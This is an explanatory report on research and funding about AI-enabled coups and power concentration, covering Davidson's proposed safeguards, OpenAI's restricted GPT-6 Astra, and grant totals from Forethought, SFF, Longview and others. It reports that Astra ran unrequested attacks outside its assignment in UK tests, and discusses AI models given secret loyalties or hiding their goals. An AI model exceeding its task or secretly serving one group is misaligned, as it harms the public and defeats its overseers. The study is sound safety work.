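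Governments could impose these measures by law or make them a condition of buying a company's AI. Davidson and colleagues want legislatures, as well as the executive branch, to have experts who can understand what the companies are doing. Armies should buy from several suppliers that do not all rely on the same company's AI. No single person should control enough robots to carry out a coup, so orders to large groups of robots might need approval from several officers, and perhaps a court could veto those orders. Autonomous weapons would have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment. A more tentative proposal would forbid these weapons to fire on the country's own citizens.

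On AXRP, Davidson added that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. He also suggested that companies deposit copies of their models in a secure place, where investigators could examine them years later with better methods. An executive who gave a model a secret loyalty could then never rule out being caught.

Anyone powerful enough to stage a coup might also be able to remove these protections. Davidson and colleagues reply that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would seize power if they already had the means but would not go to great lengths to get them. They also argue that other powerful people would resist the removal of rules that protect them too. This is persuasive about a company executive who answers to a government and a board, but less so about a popular president, because the legislators and officials who ought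 to resist may owe him their jobs.

### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

Sharing powerful AI widely can also put it in the hands of criminals. OpenAI faced this conflict in September 2026, when it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

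The restriction is sensible protection against hackers, but it also gives a few people a capability that everyone else lacks. Davidson and colleagues had recommended that defenders get access first in such cases. AI companies, the bodies that oversee them and armed forces would use the new tools to fix weaknesses in their own systems, while several people monitored that use. Access would then widen as the most important systems became secure.

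OpenAI's plans partly follow this advice. When it announced the model, the company said it would expand access and relax some of the cyber restrictions through a program called Daybreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so OpenAI was not the only organization that knew what the unrestricted model could do.

However, OpenAI decides who gets access. Davidson and colleagues worry most about insiders, so the choice of outside testers matters less than which OpenAI executives can use the unrestricted model and whether anyone outside the company can check what they do with it. Astra is unlikely to make a coup possible, since no army yet consists mostly of robots that someone could hack. But if companies get used to deciding alone who may use their most dangerous capabilities, they may still do so when a coup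 is possible.

### Could the plotter trust the AI?

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up." He imagined that a coup would take a couple of uncertain steps, each perhaps 40 percent likely, which gives 16 percent for two. He added that the chance might be higher because either a company or a president could carry one out. He thinks only a takeover by AI itself is a more important risk, but that an extra person would do more good working on coups because so few people do.

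Filan suggested that the risk of betrayal might deter a chief executive from using a secretly loyal AI to seize power. An AI that can hide its loyalty to him from everyone else might also be hiding its own goals from him. Even if he were 95 percent sure that it was loyal, he would be taking a 5 percent chance of handing power to the AI, when he already has a very comfortable life.

Davidson was not convinced. The company could have much better tests than anyone outside it, and if it had already decided the AI was safe enough to sell, adding a secret loyalty might not make it seem much riskier. He conceded that a plotter would probably want to put the AI into armies and governments faster than a cautious company would, so a real fear of losing control would make some plotters hesitate.

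British tests of Astra suggest that a plotter would have reason to fear that an AI might not stick to the plan. In simulations, the pre-release model carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. But this danger protects the public only if the plotter knows about it and takes it seriously. Otherwise the coup might succeed, and the AI could then take power from the new ruler.

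### Rival companies and stronger governments

Several competing AI companies could check each other. Davidson thinks even two would provide much of the benefit if they developed their AI separately, because each could inspect the other's systems for secret loyalties and an army could use both. Competition would help least against a head of state, because the government owns its robots and decides which software runs on them. A rival company could not install its own AI to stop a president. Competition could also end if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than the others'.

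If a government took control of AI development, it could prevent a company from seizing power, but an executive coup would become easier. Davidson and colleagues advise against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed one could still be safer than the present situation, in which little restrains either the companies or a president who demands their AI. He would prefer several regulated companies.

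Filan also worried that AI that always enforces the law could make governments too stable. The American colonies broke the law when they left Britain, and robots loyal to the Crown would have stopped them. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem, and that simply making AI obey the law might lock in too much. He pointed out that a country with an automated army cannot avoid the issue, because the way people build its robots will determine whether they support one side in a crisis or stand aside. He suggested that the robots could follow their best prediction of what the Supreme Court would decide if its judges were acting in good faith.

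AI that obeys the law could work as a safeguard where the courts deserve trust, but in a dictatorship it would protect the dictator, who makes the law. Davidson and colleagues say their proposed measures are specifically for democracies. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup because their leaders already have most of the necessary power. He admitted that the problem sometimes feels hopeless, and he could suggest little beyond encouraging people there who still have some power to act early. Other countries could refuse to sell powerful AI to such governments, but he expects this would only delay them until China could supply it.

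### Forethought's later work

Forethought has since paid more attention to power between countries. Davidson and colleagues had already warned that a coup in the country with the best AI could give its leaders control over the rest of the world. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's space launch capacity. They consider whether the United States could then keep rivals out, and how those rivals might fight back with jamming, hacking, lasers and strikes on launch sites.

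Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but to hold back from using them. Davidson argued earlier on the AXRP podcast that a democratic United States would probably not dominate everyone else, because many of the groups that share power there value trade and friendly relations with other countries. A dictator could ignore those groups, so the restraint Parrack expects could depend on who governs.

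James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, which Forethought published the same week, is about how much a model gains from using more computing power on a task. Early reasoning models improved when they could think for longer, but only up to about the length they had practiced in training. A model trained with up to 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning would not benefit from a million. Tillman thinks AI companies have recently begun to overcome this limit, at least in some fields, so a model may keep improving on a task when given far more computing power than it used on any task in training.

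He expects this to make it much harder for evaluators to rule out dangerous capabilities. It would also complicate the advice to prevent exclusive access by sharing AI. A legislature's experts might have the same model as the company that built it, but if the company could use a thousand times as much computing power on each problem, it would still have capabilities they lacked.

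## Who has paid for this work, and how much?

AI safety donors spend a few million dollars a year on research into AI and political power, judging by the sums they publish. Most of that supports Forethought, where Davidson works, and ACS Research (Alignment of Complex Systems), Jan Kulveit's group in Prague. Several donors have also issued larger calls for proposals since 2024. All the totals are rough because donors mostly fund whole organizations, which also work on other things.

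### Forethought's budget and backers

According to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026, enough for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for about 16 if it could raise the money. It already had enough to run until mid-December 2026 on the smaller budget. It was asking for another $2.4 million to continue at that size until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand.

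Coups were one of five research topics on Forethought's list for 2026. The others were how AI systems should behave, what a very good future would require, whether people could make deals with AI systems to reduce the risk of a takeover, and the governance of space. Some of this work also concerns power, such as the research on how an AI system should respond when someone asks it to help them seek power. If half the smaller budget went to questions about power, which is only a guess, Forethought would be spending about $2 million a year on them.

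Longview and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated Forethought and recommend it to donors in their networks, but the fundraising appeal does not name those donors or list the amounts they gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $103,000 for Forethought in 2025, which would cover about nine days of the 2026 budget. Most of the money must therefore come from elsewhere, probably much of it from private donors whom Longview and Coefficient advised.

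Coefficient's and Longview's endorsements of Forethought are not fully independent, because Coefficient helped fund Longview. In October 2024 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave Longview $15,961,273 in general support. It also made two other grants to Longview totaling $4.6 million, one for general support and one for sharing information about effective giving. None of this money was specifically for research on power.

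### The Future of Life Institute's 13 projects

The earliest call came in 2024, when the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for work against the concentration of power through AI. It funded 13 projects, according to its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The institute expected each project to cost between $100,000 and $500,000, so 13 would total between $1.3 million and $6.5 million. If it kept to its $4 million limit, the average grant was at most about $308,000. Projects could last three years, and the institute committed money one year at a time, so the call may have added only $1 million to $2 million to each year's spending.

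Some of the projects study political power directly. One team is building an index of how AI helps governments, including those of mature democracies, become more authoritarian. Another is reviewing the laws and programs behind mass surveillance, using research on terrorism and emergency powers. An organization called Formation Research is trying to forecast how likely some group is to "lock in" its power for a very long time.

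Other grants went to journalism and law. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is investigating how AI developers gain influence over politics and the military, and the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Two institutes are working out when American antitrust agencies should consider national security in cases about AI companies.

At least three projects are mainly technical. The Center for AI Safety is using its grant to prepare its own call for proposals on safeguards that users cannot easily remove from openly released models. Mila, an AI research center in Montreal, is simulating social settings to test defenses against manipulation by AI. OpenMined is building a system that would let news organizations and other data owners keep control of their data and charge for each query. These projects might all help to spread power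 more widely, but they are not research on who would hold it, so the institute spent less than the full $4 million on that question.

### How much of the 2025 Survival and Flourishing round was about power?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a sum for every organization it supports, so its rounds are the best place to measure the share that goes to this subject. Its freedom and fairness tracks existed by 2024, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Deger Turan, one of that year's main-track recommenders, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, released a few months later.

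In 2025, twelve recommenders advised Tallinn to give away $34.33 million. Applicants could flag their applications for the freedom track, the fairness track or both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down the money by these flags:

- $10.71 million for applications flagged for both
- $3.60 million for fairness only
- $1.11 million for freedom only
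- $18.91 million for applications with neither flag

Flagged applications therefore received $15.42 million, or 45 percent of the total. This is almost certainly far more than went to research on AI and power. Applicants chose the flags themselves and had little reason not to, since a flag could only attract more attention. More than two-thirds of the flagged money went to applicants who had chosen both flags. The announcement does not identify the flagged applications, so nobody outside the fund can check how many were about power.

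A narrow count includes only the two organizations behind the most developed arguments. ACS Research was recommended for $706,000 and Forethought for $103,000, together 2.4 percent of the round. Even this total covers some unrelated work, because both recommendations were for general support and ACS also researches AI alignment.

A fair estimate is between 2.4 and 45 percent. The table below adds five organizations that work mainly on how people govern themselves or how important institutions make decisions. The AI & Democracy Foundation and the Plurality Institute work on democratic and cooperative methods of decision-making, and the Odyssean Institute promotes citizens' assemblies. The Meaning Alignment Institute looks for ways to make AI and institutions serve what people value. The Effective Institutions Project tries to improve the decisions of powerful institutions and advises donors.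 The 2026 amounts come from the grant list on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website.

| Organization | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Research | $706,000 | $1,580,000 |
| Forethought | $103,000 | – |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | $354,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $378,000 | $2,192,000 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $149,000 | $157,000 |
| Odyssean Institute | $79,000 | – |
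| Plurality Institute | $100,000 | – |
| **Total** | **$1,710,000** | **$4,283,000** |
| **Share of the round** | **5.0%** | **6.7%** |

The 2025 share would be higher under other reasonable choices about which organizations to count. GovAI, where Garfinkel and Patell have written about states and automation, received $756,000 that year, and including it would raise the share to 7.2 percent. Adding the AI Futures Project, which received $2,035,000 and is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario partly about which people end up controlling advanced AI, would raise it to 13 percent. But most of both organizations' work concerns other questions, so about 5 percent seems the most defensible figure for 2025, and a figure much above 13 percent would be hard to justify.

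Some of this money may never have been paid. A recommendation is advice to Tallinn, who can change it or find a grant too difficult to make. About $9.7 million of the round was in matching pledges, which he pays only if the organization raises money from other people. ACS had to raise $204,000 elsewhere by the end of 2025 to collect $306,000 of its $706,000. The Effective Institutions Project had chosen a rate of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it needed to raise over $1.4 million to collect $358,000 of its $378,000. In all, 39 percent of the money in the 2025 column depended on matching.

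### What the freedom and fairness recommenders chose

The fund had expected its three freedom-track recommenders to advise on $2 million to $4 million. They recommended $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six main-track recommenders did. The three fairness-track recommenders had the same expected budget but recommended $1.8 million.

These amounts depend on both Tallinn and the recommenders, because he states how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. The large freedom total therefore suggests that he found the freedom recommenders' choices unusually persuasive, but it doesn't mean he wanted to spend seven or eight times as much on freedom as on fairness.

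The freedom recommenders' largest sum, $1,561,000, was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. MIRI worries about AI systems taking power from all of humanity, and it would worry about this even if people shared power evenly. The next largest sums were about $1 million for PIBBSS, a group that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, $749,000 for a technology and security center at the RAND Corporation, and $689,000 for ACS.

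MIRI may have received so much of its money from the freedom track because two of its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were recommenders on the main track. Recommenders on another track could assess MIRI without judging a colleague's employer. The main track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI.

Recommenders also largely ignored the boundaries between tracks, as the fund acknowledged, so a track's name is a poor guide to what its recommenders funded. Applications flagged for freedom, including those flagged for both tracks, received $11.82 million in total. The freedom recommenders must therefore have directed at least $2.2 million of their $13.99 million to applicants who had not flagged their applications for freedom. Applications flagged for fairness received $14.31 million, at least $12.5 million of it from people outside the fairness track.

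Nearly all of the recommendation for ACS came from the freedom track. Its recommenders were Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects gradual disempowerment to happen by default and to end in extinction, Nell Watson, and a third who chose to remain anonymous. The fund's method favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so one person could account for much of the $689,000. The freedom track recommended only $6,000 for Forethought. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had written about harms that accumulate until society collapses, was on the fairness track, which recommended nothing for ACS and $17,000 for Forethought.

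These differences do not amount to a careful ranking of ideas. Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had spent well over the required number of hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely substantially on heuristics. A small sum for Forethought may mean only that the recommenders knew it had other donors.

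### Moskovitz joins the 2026 round

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) planned to distribute $10 million to $20 million through its main track and $2 million to $4 million through each of its other two tracks. The three tracks are now expected to distribute a total of $63.64 million, more than twice the planned maximum of $28 million.

The increase seems to come almost entirely from a new donor. The fund's list names Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, as a second source for many of the 2026 grants. Those entries give two sums, and the layout suggests the second is his. If so, Moskovitz is contributing about $29.0 million and Tallinn about $34.1 million, including matching pledges. Tallinn's share is almost exactly the size of the whole 2025 round.

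ACS's total more than doubled to $1.58 million, of which $622,000 appears to be from Moskovitz and $228,000 depends on matching donations. That total is 2.5 percent of the round, almost the same share as in the narrow count for 2025, even though Forethought is not on the list. Forethought may not have applied, since it already had money for most of the year. Another $100,000 went to an organization called GD Research. If the initials stand for gradual disempowerment, the share would be 2.6 percent.

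The broader count grew from 5.0 to 6.7 percent only because of one organization, the Effective Institutions Project. Its funding rose from $378,000 to nearly $2.2 million, of which about $1.7 million appears to be from Moskovitz. Without this organization, the share would have fallen from 3.9 to 3.3 percent. Counting newcomers would not change much. The AI Objectives Institute, which works on AI tools for public deliberation, received $312,000, and the Windfall Trust, which is concerned with sharing the wealth that AI creates, received $16,000.

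Both donors also have a financial connection to the subject. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026), and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic too. They have made, or stand to make, part of their money from companies whose power some of this research is about. This does not seem to have made them avoid those companies' critics. In the 2026 round they are giving nearly $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. Their investments could still have a subtler effect, such as a preference for research on getting AI companies to adopt safeguards over research on breaking them up or taxing them heavily, but the list of grants is not detailed enough to test that.

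### Two large calls in 2026

Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call could change these proportions quickly. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, for 6 to 18 months at first, and was open to larger ones. It also offered to fund individuals moving into the field, usually for about three months. Longview gave no total budget in the call. Ten grants in the typical range would cost between $1 million a year (about a quarter of Forethought's smaller budget) and $20 million a year (more than all the other known spending on the subject combined). Applications closed on July 2, so the first grants would come in the second half of 2026.

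*Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a related call from Astralis Foundation and its partner Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can influence AI. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the deadline is October 23. One theme is how these countries could build leverage, for instance through their place in the chip supply chain. This resembles the argument about workers, although a government with such leverage might not use it for its citizens.

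| Date | Funder | Recipient or call | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Call on power concentration | Up to $4 million | 13 projects funded |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | ACS Research | $706,000 | $306,000 conditional on matching |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Forethought | $103,000 | Recommended |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | ACS Research | $1,580,000 | $228,000 conditional on matching |
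| 2026 | Longview Philanthropy | Call on extreme power concentration | $100,000 to $2 million a year per grant | Closed July 2 |
| 2026 | Astralis Foundation | Call on middle powers | About $10 million | Open until October 23 |

### Compared with AI safety giving as a whole

According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of the fund's 2025 round went to AI. Most of the rest went to biosecurity and to a mixture of causes that included fertility and longevity. ACS and Forethought received 2.8 percent of the AI money, and the seven organizations in the first table received 5.9 percent.

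Tallinn is also a fairly small donor compared with Moskovitz. The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, plus the 2025 round, come to about $146 million since 2019. Coefficient Giving directed several times as much in 2025 alone, though across all its causes. Coefficient Giving is a better guide to the field's priorities, and its commitment to technical research is much larger than anything in the table above. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on it in five months.

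Forethought's smaller budget for 2026 and the amount recommended for ACS that year add up to about $5.7 million, a seventh of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend through one technical call. This total counts everything the two organizations do as research on power, but it leaves out the Future of Life Institute's projects, Longview's new grants and relevant work inside larger organizations such as GovAI. Even if these doubled the total, research on power would still be a small part of AI safety giving.

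Small sums can still matter in a field this new. Forethought's two budgets both come to a little under $320,000 per full-time employee, including events and overhead. At that rate, a grant of $2 million a year from Longview would pay for six more people, nearly half as many as Forethought now employs. The field may therefore be limited less by money than by the number of people who could do the work well. Longview seems to agree, since it offers to pay individuals while they learn the subject.

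### Who paid for the ideas in the first place?

Donors' lists leave out much of the cost of this research, because other employers were paying many of the authors. David Duvenaud and David Krueger, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with four others, are professors in Toronto and Montreal. Their co-author Turan was running Metaculus. The study that looked for disempowerment in conversations with Claude had two lead authors, both employed by Anthropic. Universities and public research agencies had paid for nearly all of the historical research on riots, oil and coups, and AI safety donors had paid for none of it.

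The large recommendations for ACS also came after its best-known paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues released in January 2025. The fund announced its $706,000 for the group later that year, and seems to have been responding to an idea that had already attracted attention. But earlier donors had paid for the time ACS members spent developing the argument, perhaps expecting them to work on something else. General support gives researchers that freedom, but it also makes it hard to tell which donor paid for which idea.

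The intelligence curse essays are the clearest case of work done before funding arrived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients in 2025 and 2026 do not include Drago, Laine or their company, Workshop Labs. The Future of Life Institute interviewed Drago on its podcast, but that doesn't show that it paid for the writing. Laine published his first post under a pseudonym, as people often do with uncommissioned work. The two may have written the series in their own time, or a private donor may have supported them.

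By 2026, Longview was offering to fund researchers to model the intelligence curse, among other threats. Its call also invites applications from economists who want to move into the subject, so the first people paid specifically to study the curse may have had no part in proposing it.

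## What do the funders' calls for proposals ask for and leave out?

Funders' published priorities on AI and power narrowed between 2024 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 call covered corporate monopoly, redistribution and publicly controlled AI. Longview's 2026 call focuses on the risk that a small group could take lasting control of everyone else. Political economy is one of its twelve priority areas, and most of the others concern AI systems, company policy, law and oversight.

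### The Future of Life Institute's broad call

The Future of Life Institute defined "power" in three ways. The first is owning, or being able to exploit, a decisive share of the world's money, labor or materials. The second is controlling what people see, through the media or algorithms, and the third is political authority. Under this definition, a company with no political ambitions would still be a problem if it owned enough of the world's resources.

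The institute described three dangers. Governments could use AI to watch people and manipulate public debate until democracy collapsed. A few AI companies could become monopolies stronger than elected governments, with whole industries depending on them. AI systems could come to run so much of the economy and politics that no human was in charge. In the first two cases, the institute expected most people to become "economically irrelevant and politically impotent."

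The institute suggested several topics that an economist or political scientist would recognize. One was "public AI," developed outside ordinary companies and under more public control. Another was how people could keep control of their lives once their labor had lost its value, including through forms of redistribution "beyond taxation." The institute also wanted ways to make AI companies share their benefits instead of maximizing profit, and suggested learning from the failure to restrain the fossil fuel industry. Other topics were lawsuits against abuses of power by AI companies, AI assistants loyal to their individual users, and new methods for finding out what the public wants.

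The call for proposals expressed doubt about open-source AI as a remedy for concentrated power. Its reasons were that today's technology giants became enormously powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives, and that the benefits of openness often go to whoever already has the most resources. It asked for research on when open source had spread power and when it had concentrated it.

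The institute discouraged five kinds of project:

- those that dismissed AI's rapid progress, the need for safety or known technical weaknesses
- those that only reinforced existing checks on concentrated power
- those that equated democratization with giving more people access to AI
- those likely to transfer power to AI systems themselves
- those not focused on AI

The second exclusion matters most for political economy. An applicant who wanted stricter enforcement of ordinary antitrust law would have needed an idea specific to AI. Most of the 13 grants went to subjects other than public AI and redistribution, so the call is a better guide to the institute's interests than to the research it funded.

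### Freedom and fairness at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* explains the two values in its title but lists no research topics. It describes a fair society as one where people's chances in life don't depend, when this can be avoided, on circumstances they didn't deserve, such as the family they were born into. In a free society, people can pursue their own goals without fearing arbitrary interference from those in power.

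The definition of freedom resembles one the philosopher Philip Pettit developed in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By this standard, people under a generous owner of all the world's AI would be unfree even if he left them alone.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund names two dangers. The first is that AI could entrench existing inequality, because people who already have advantages could use it to secure them and push its burdens onto people who are worse off. The second is that AI could make it much easier to exercise authority over others.

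The fund created separate tracks because it thinks each value has come to sound left-wing or right-wing, although everyone would benefit from both. It also thinks a search for bipartisan consensus tends to neglect such values. Recommenders who strongly believe in a track's value judge its applications. The fund adds that it does not want to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general. The rationale excludes very little else, so what gets funded depends almost entirely on the recommenders.

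### Longview's twelve priority areas

Longview Philanthropy defines its subject as a small group gaining durable control over everyone else's lives. It lists seven possible sources of such control: knowledge work, money, the systems behind government and market decisions, autonomous weapons, surveillance, information and culture, and scientific research. It thinks hard-to-reverse steps could happen within five years. A resulting regime could outlast its founders, since AI could preserve their goals after they died and foreign powers might be too weak to intervene.

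The call names three mechanisms: the loss of employees, soldiers and officials who could object; exclusive access to the best AI; and AI loyal to one person or group, openly or in secret. A secretly loyal model used across governments and markets could make millions of slightly biased decisions, each too small to notice, that strengthen the person or group it serves and weaken their opponents.

| Type of work | Priority areas |
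|---|---|
| AI systems | AI integrity and secret loyalties; law-following AI; AI tools to inform and empower citizens |
| Company policy | Frontier company policies against extreme power concentration |
| Limits on government | Oversight of AI in government; preventing misuse of autonomous weapons; protecting against AI-enabled mass surveillance |
| Economy and political institutions | Political economy for a changed world |
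| International distribution | Building compute in democracies |
| General research and recruitment | Foundational research; situation monitoring; field-building |

Much of the requested work is quite specific. Researchers could detect tampering by comparing a short digital fingerprint of a model with one held by an independent registry. Lawyers could work out whether an AI should refuse an order that looks valid but a court would probably strike down. Companies could set "red lines" for what they will supply to governments. Governments could be required to keep AI systems' logs as official records so that judges and legislators could examine them later.

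In the political economy area, Longview wants designs for new markets, taxes and systems of redistribution, and research on unemployment, wages and the intelligence curse. Longview also asks for ways to provide security without putting all AI under one authority, because a sudden economic shock might lead a country to nationalize AI development.

Longview includes these subjects because it thinks a society that handles them badly is more likely to end in despotism. Poverty and unemployment matter in this call mainly because they could help someone take power. A proposal about people who lose their wages but still live in a working democracy would therefore fit this call less well than the 2024 one.

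Political economists could also apply under foundational research, which mentions institutional economics and political philosophy, so "one in twelve" slightly understates their opportunities. But Longview has no area for gradual disempowerment, and its definition excludes a world in which AI systems leave *all* humans powerless, a case the Future of Life Institute had included.

### What Longview turns away

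Longview wants proposals to focus tightly on extreme concentration of power through AI. It treats AI safety, existing inequalities and general technology policy as adjacent issues. It also wants proposals to look beyond the AI of mid-2026. On weapons, for instance, it is more interested in future forces that a few people could command than in current disputes about human control and the laws of war.

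Longview prefers work that produces something useful in months rather than years and does more than add slightly to the literature, though it says it is open to long projects. Historical research like that behind the arguments about conscription and oil often takes years, so it is a poor fit for this preference unless someone can reuse existing data. The project description in Longview's application is only 300 words long, whereas the Future of Life Institute asked for up to eight pages and sent them to outside experts.

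Longview's call lists law, political science, economics and computer science "or a related field" for professors who want time off from teaching. Sociology could count as a related field, but the call does not mention it. Longview's other examples of people it would like to support include political economists, former military officers, civil servants, investigative journalists and founders of organizations.

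Longview's call for proposals leaves out monopoly and antitrust. It worries about one company getting far ahead, but its remedies are mostly rules for how that company behaves and whom it supplies. The closest it comes to public AI is a suggestion to design "public-private structures that keep control distributed."

Neither call mentions unions, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rationale doesn't either. Yet the argument about labor leverage depends on whether workers can organize while employers still need them. Researchers could study which occupations will keep that leverage longest, or what lasting protections workers could win with it. An applicant might fit such a project into Longview's call, but no funder has asked for it.

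Longview and the Future of Life Institute also exclude, or at least don't request, some different approaches. Longview will not fund partisan proposals or attempts to influence elections. American tax law bars charities of its kind from supporting candidates, so Longview had no choice about part of this rule. Longview also does not list a ban on superhuman AI among its priorities, although a ban would prevent anyone from using such AI to take power.

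### Coefficient Giving's call does not mention the subject

Open Philanthropy's call on AI governance, which stayed open under the Coefficient Giving name until January 25, 2026, does not mention power concentration. Its six subject areas are technical governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. It mentions antitrust once, as an example of a legal question. The catastrophes the call describes are malicious people misusing AI and humans losing control of it.

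In a footnote to an earlier version, Open Philanthropy listed disruption of "the geopolitical balance of power" by rapid technological change as an extreme risk. That came a little closer, but it is about relations between countries. Most of the suggested reading was about AI takeover, forecasts and AI companies' safety policies.

Leaving power out of the call does not necessarily mean the funder was indifferent to it. Open Philanthropy wrote the call in 2024, before the main papers on coups and gradual disempowerment appeared, and a researcher on coups could have applied under strategic analysis. When Coefficient closed the call, it decided that its staff should spend more time looking for important gaps themselves, so any new interest in power might show up first in grants to people it had approached.

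Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups paper with Davidson, later announced a new article on the subject in *New 80k problem profile*. A Coefficient employee commented that the risk seemed at least as great as that of an AI takeover, and invited people with plans in the area to apply to their team for career funding. The employee hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027.

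Coefficient has since opened a call about AI and poorer countries. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it expected to give $10 million to $30 million for research, policy and other work on how AI affects health and wellbeing in those countries, but not for building AI tools. Who gains from AI is an economic and political question, so Coefficient may be addressing part of the subject of AI and political power through global health.

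Among smaller funders, the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, comes closest to addressing gradual disempowerment in its funding area *II. Coordination and accountability*. It suggests that people should keep control over a decision in three cases: if their control improves the result, if it is right in itself (for instance because the decision would otherwise lack legitimacy), or if they could never get it back. The institute asks for evidence and tools to identify these cases, and for ways to detect oversight that exists only on paper. Its grants are typically only $30,000 to $100,000, and those in this area are smaller. The call is open until October 31, 2026, and the institute judges every project by whether it reduces existential risk from AI.

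### How power concentration rose to second place

In June 2025, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its ranking of world problems (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*). It had ranked AI first since 2016, but mainly because AI might develop harmful goals of its own. The new entry replaced a more speculative one about "stable totalitarianism," because the organization wanted to focus on the scenarios it considered most urgent. It suggested that an extra person might even do more good working on power grabs than on AI takeover, since so few people were working on power grabs.

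80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration second on its list, after AI systems that seek power themselves and ahead of engineered pandemics. Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced this order in January. Gradual disempowerment is lower, among what 80,000 Hours calls emerging priorities.

Forethought, a research group, reports in *Donate* that 80,000 Hours told the group its work was one of the main influences on the new ranking. 80,000 Hours' own pages support this. *AI-enabled power grabs*, 80,000 Hours' first profile of the problem, notes that it is largely based on the coups paper. Hadshar, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as a Forethought researcher, wrote the longer article that followed. The ranking page also names Coefficient Giving and Forethought among the advisers 80,000 Hours mainly relies on.

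The 80,000 Hours ranking is good evidence of Forethought's influence but only weak evidence that Forethought is right. Hadshar did get comments from people with other views, including Duvenaud and Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. 80,000 Hours warns that it is far from confident in the exact order of its list and is fairly sure some of it is wrong.

Longview and Coefficient recommend Forethought to donors, and Forethought quotes Zach Freitas-Groff, an AI program officer at Longview, praising Forethought's influence on how AI companies think about coups. Forethought has also begun to support newcomers. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, offered seed funding, advice and introductions to funders. It asked for expertise in fields including democratic backsliding and antitrust. Longview's call, which closed five months later, did not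 mention either field.

### Did funders lead researchers or follow them?

The Future of Life Institute began reviewing applications on July 30, 2024, before the best-known papers came out. Kulveit and colleagues released theirs about six months later. One of the institute's aims was to find out who was working on the problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also created its two tracks in 2024. Scholars such as Dafoe and Garfinkel had raised many of the same concerns years earlier.

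Longview seems to have adopted ideas that researchers published first. Two of its three mechanisms, exclusive access and singular loyalties, are risk factors from the 2025 coups paper, and its "intelligence resource curse" is Drago and Laine's idea. Many of the safeguards it wants to fund, such as published model specifications and audits for secret loyalties, are also in the coups paper. The order of publication isn't conclusive, because a funder evaluating a research group can discuss ideas with it long before either publishes them.

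The calls were also far apart. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours reports that as of September 2025 it knew of only one public grant round on the subject, a $4 million program (presumably the Future of Life Institute's), although more money was available privately. Researchers developed all the main ideas between the calls. The early call showed that a donor was interested, but the theories that later funders adopted mostly came from elsewhere.

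### Is the narrow focus justified?

Much of the case for a narrow focus is that few people work on extreme concentrations of power driven by AI. The career advice group 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen, whereas many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society already try to prevent ordinary concentrations of power. Another 30 people might double the size of the smaller field but would add little to the work on inequality. A dictatorship enforced by machines might also be permanent, while ordinary inequality can be reduced later.

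Hadshar warns in the article that work on this risk could also do harm by giving ambitious people ideas, provoking those who stand to gain from concentrated power, or starting a scramble to seize power first. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. It prefers audits and transparency, which are hard to misuse, to detailed descriptions of how a coup would work. Longview's call fits this advice fairly well.

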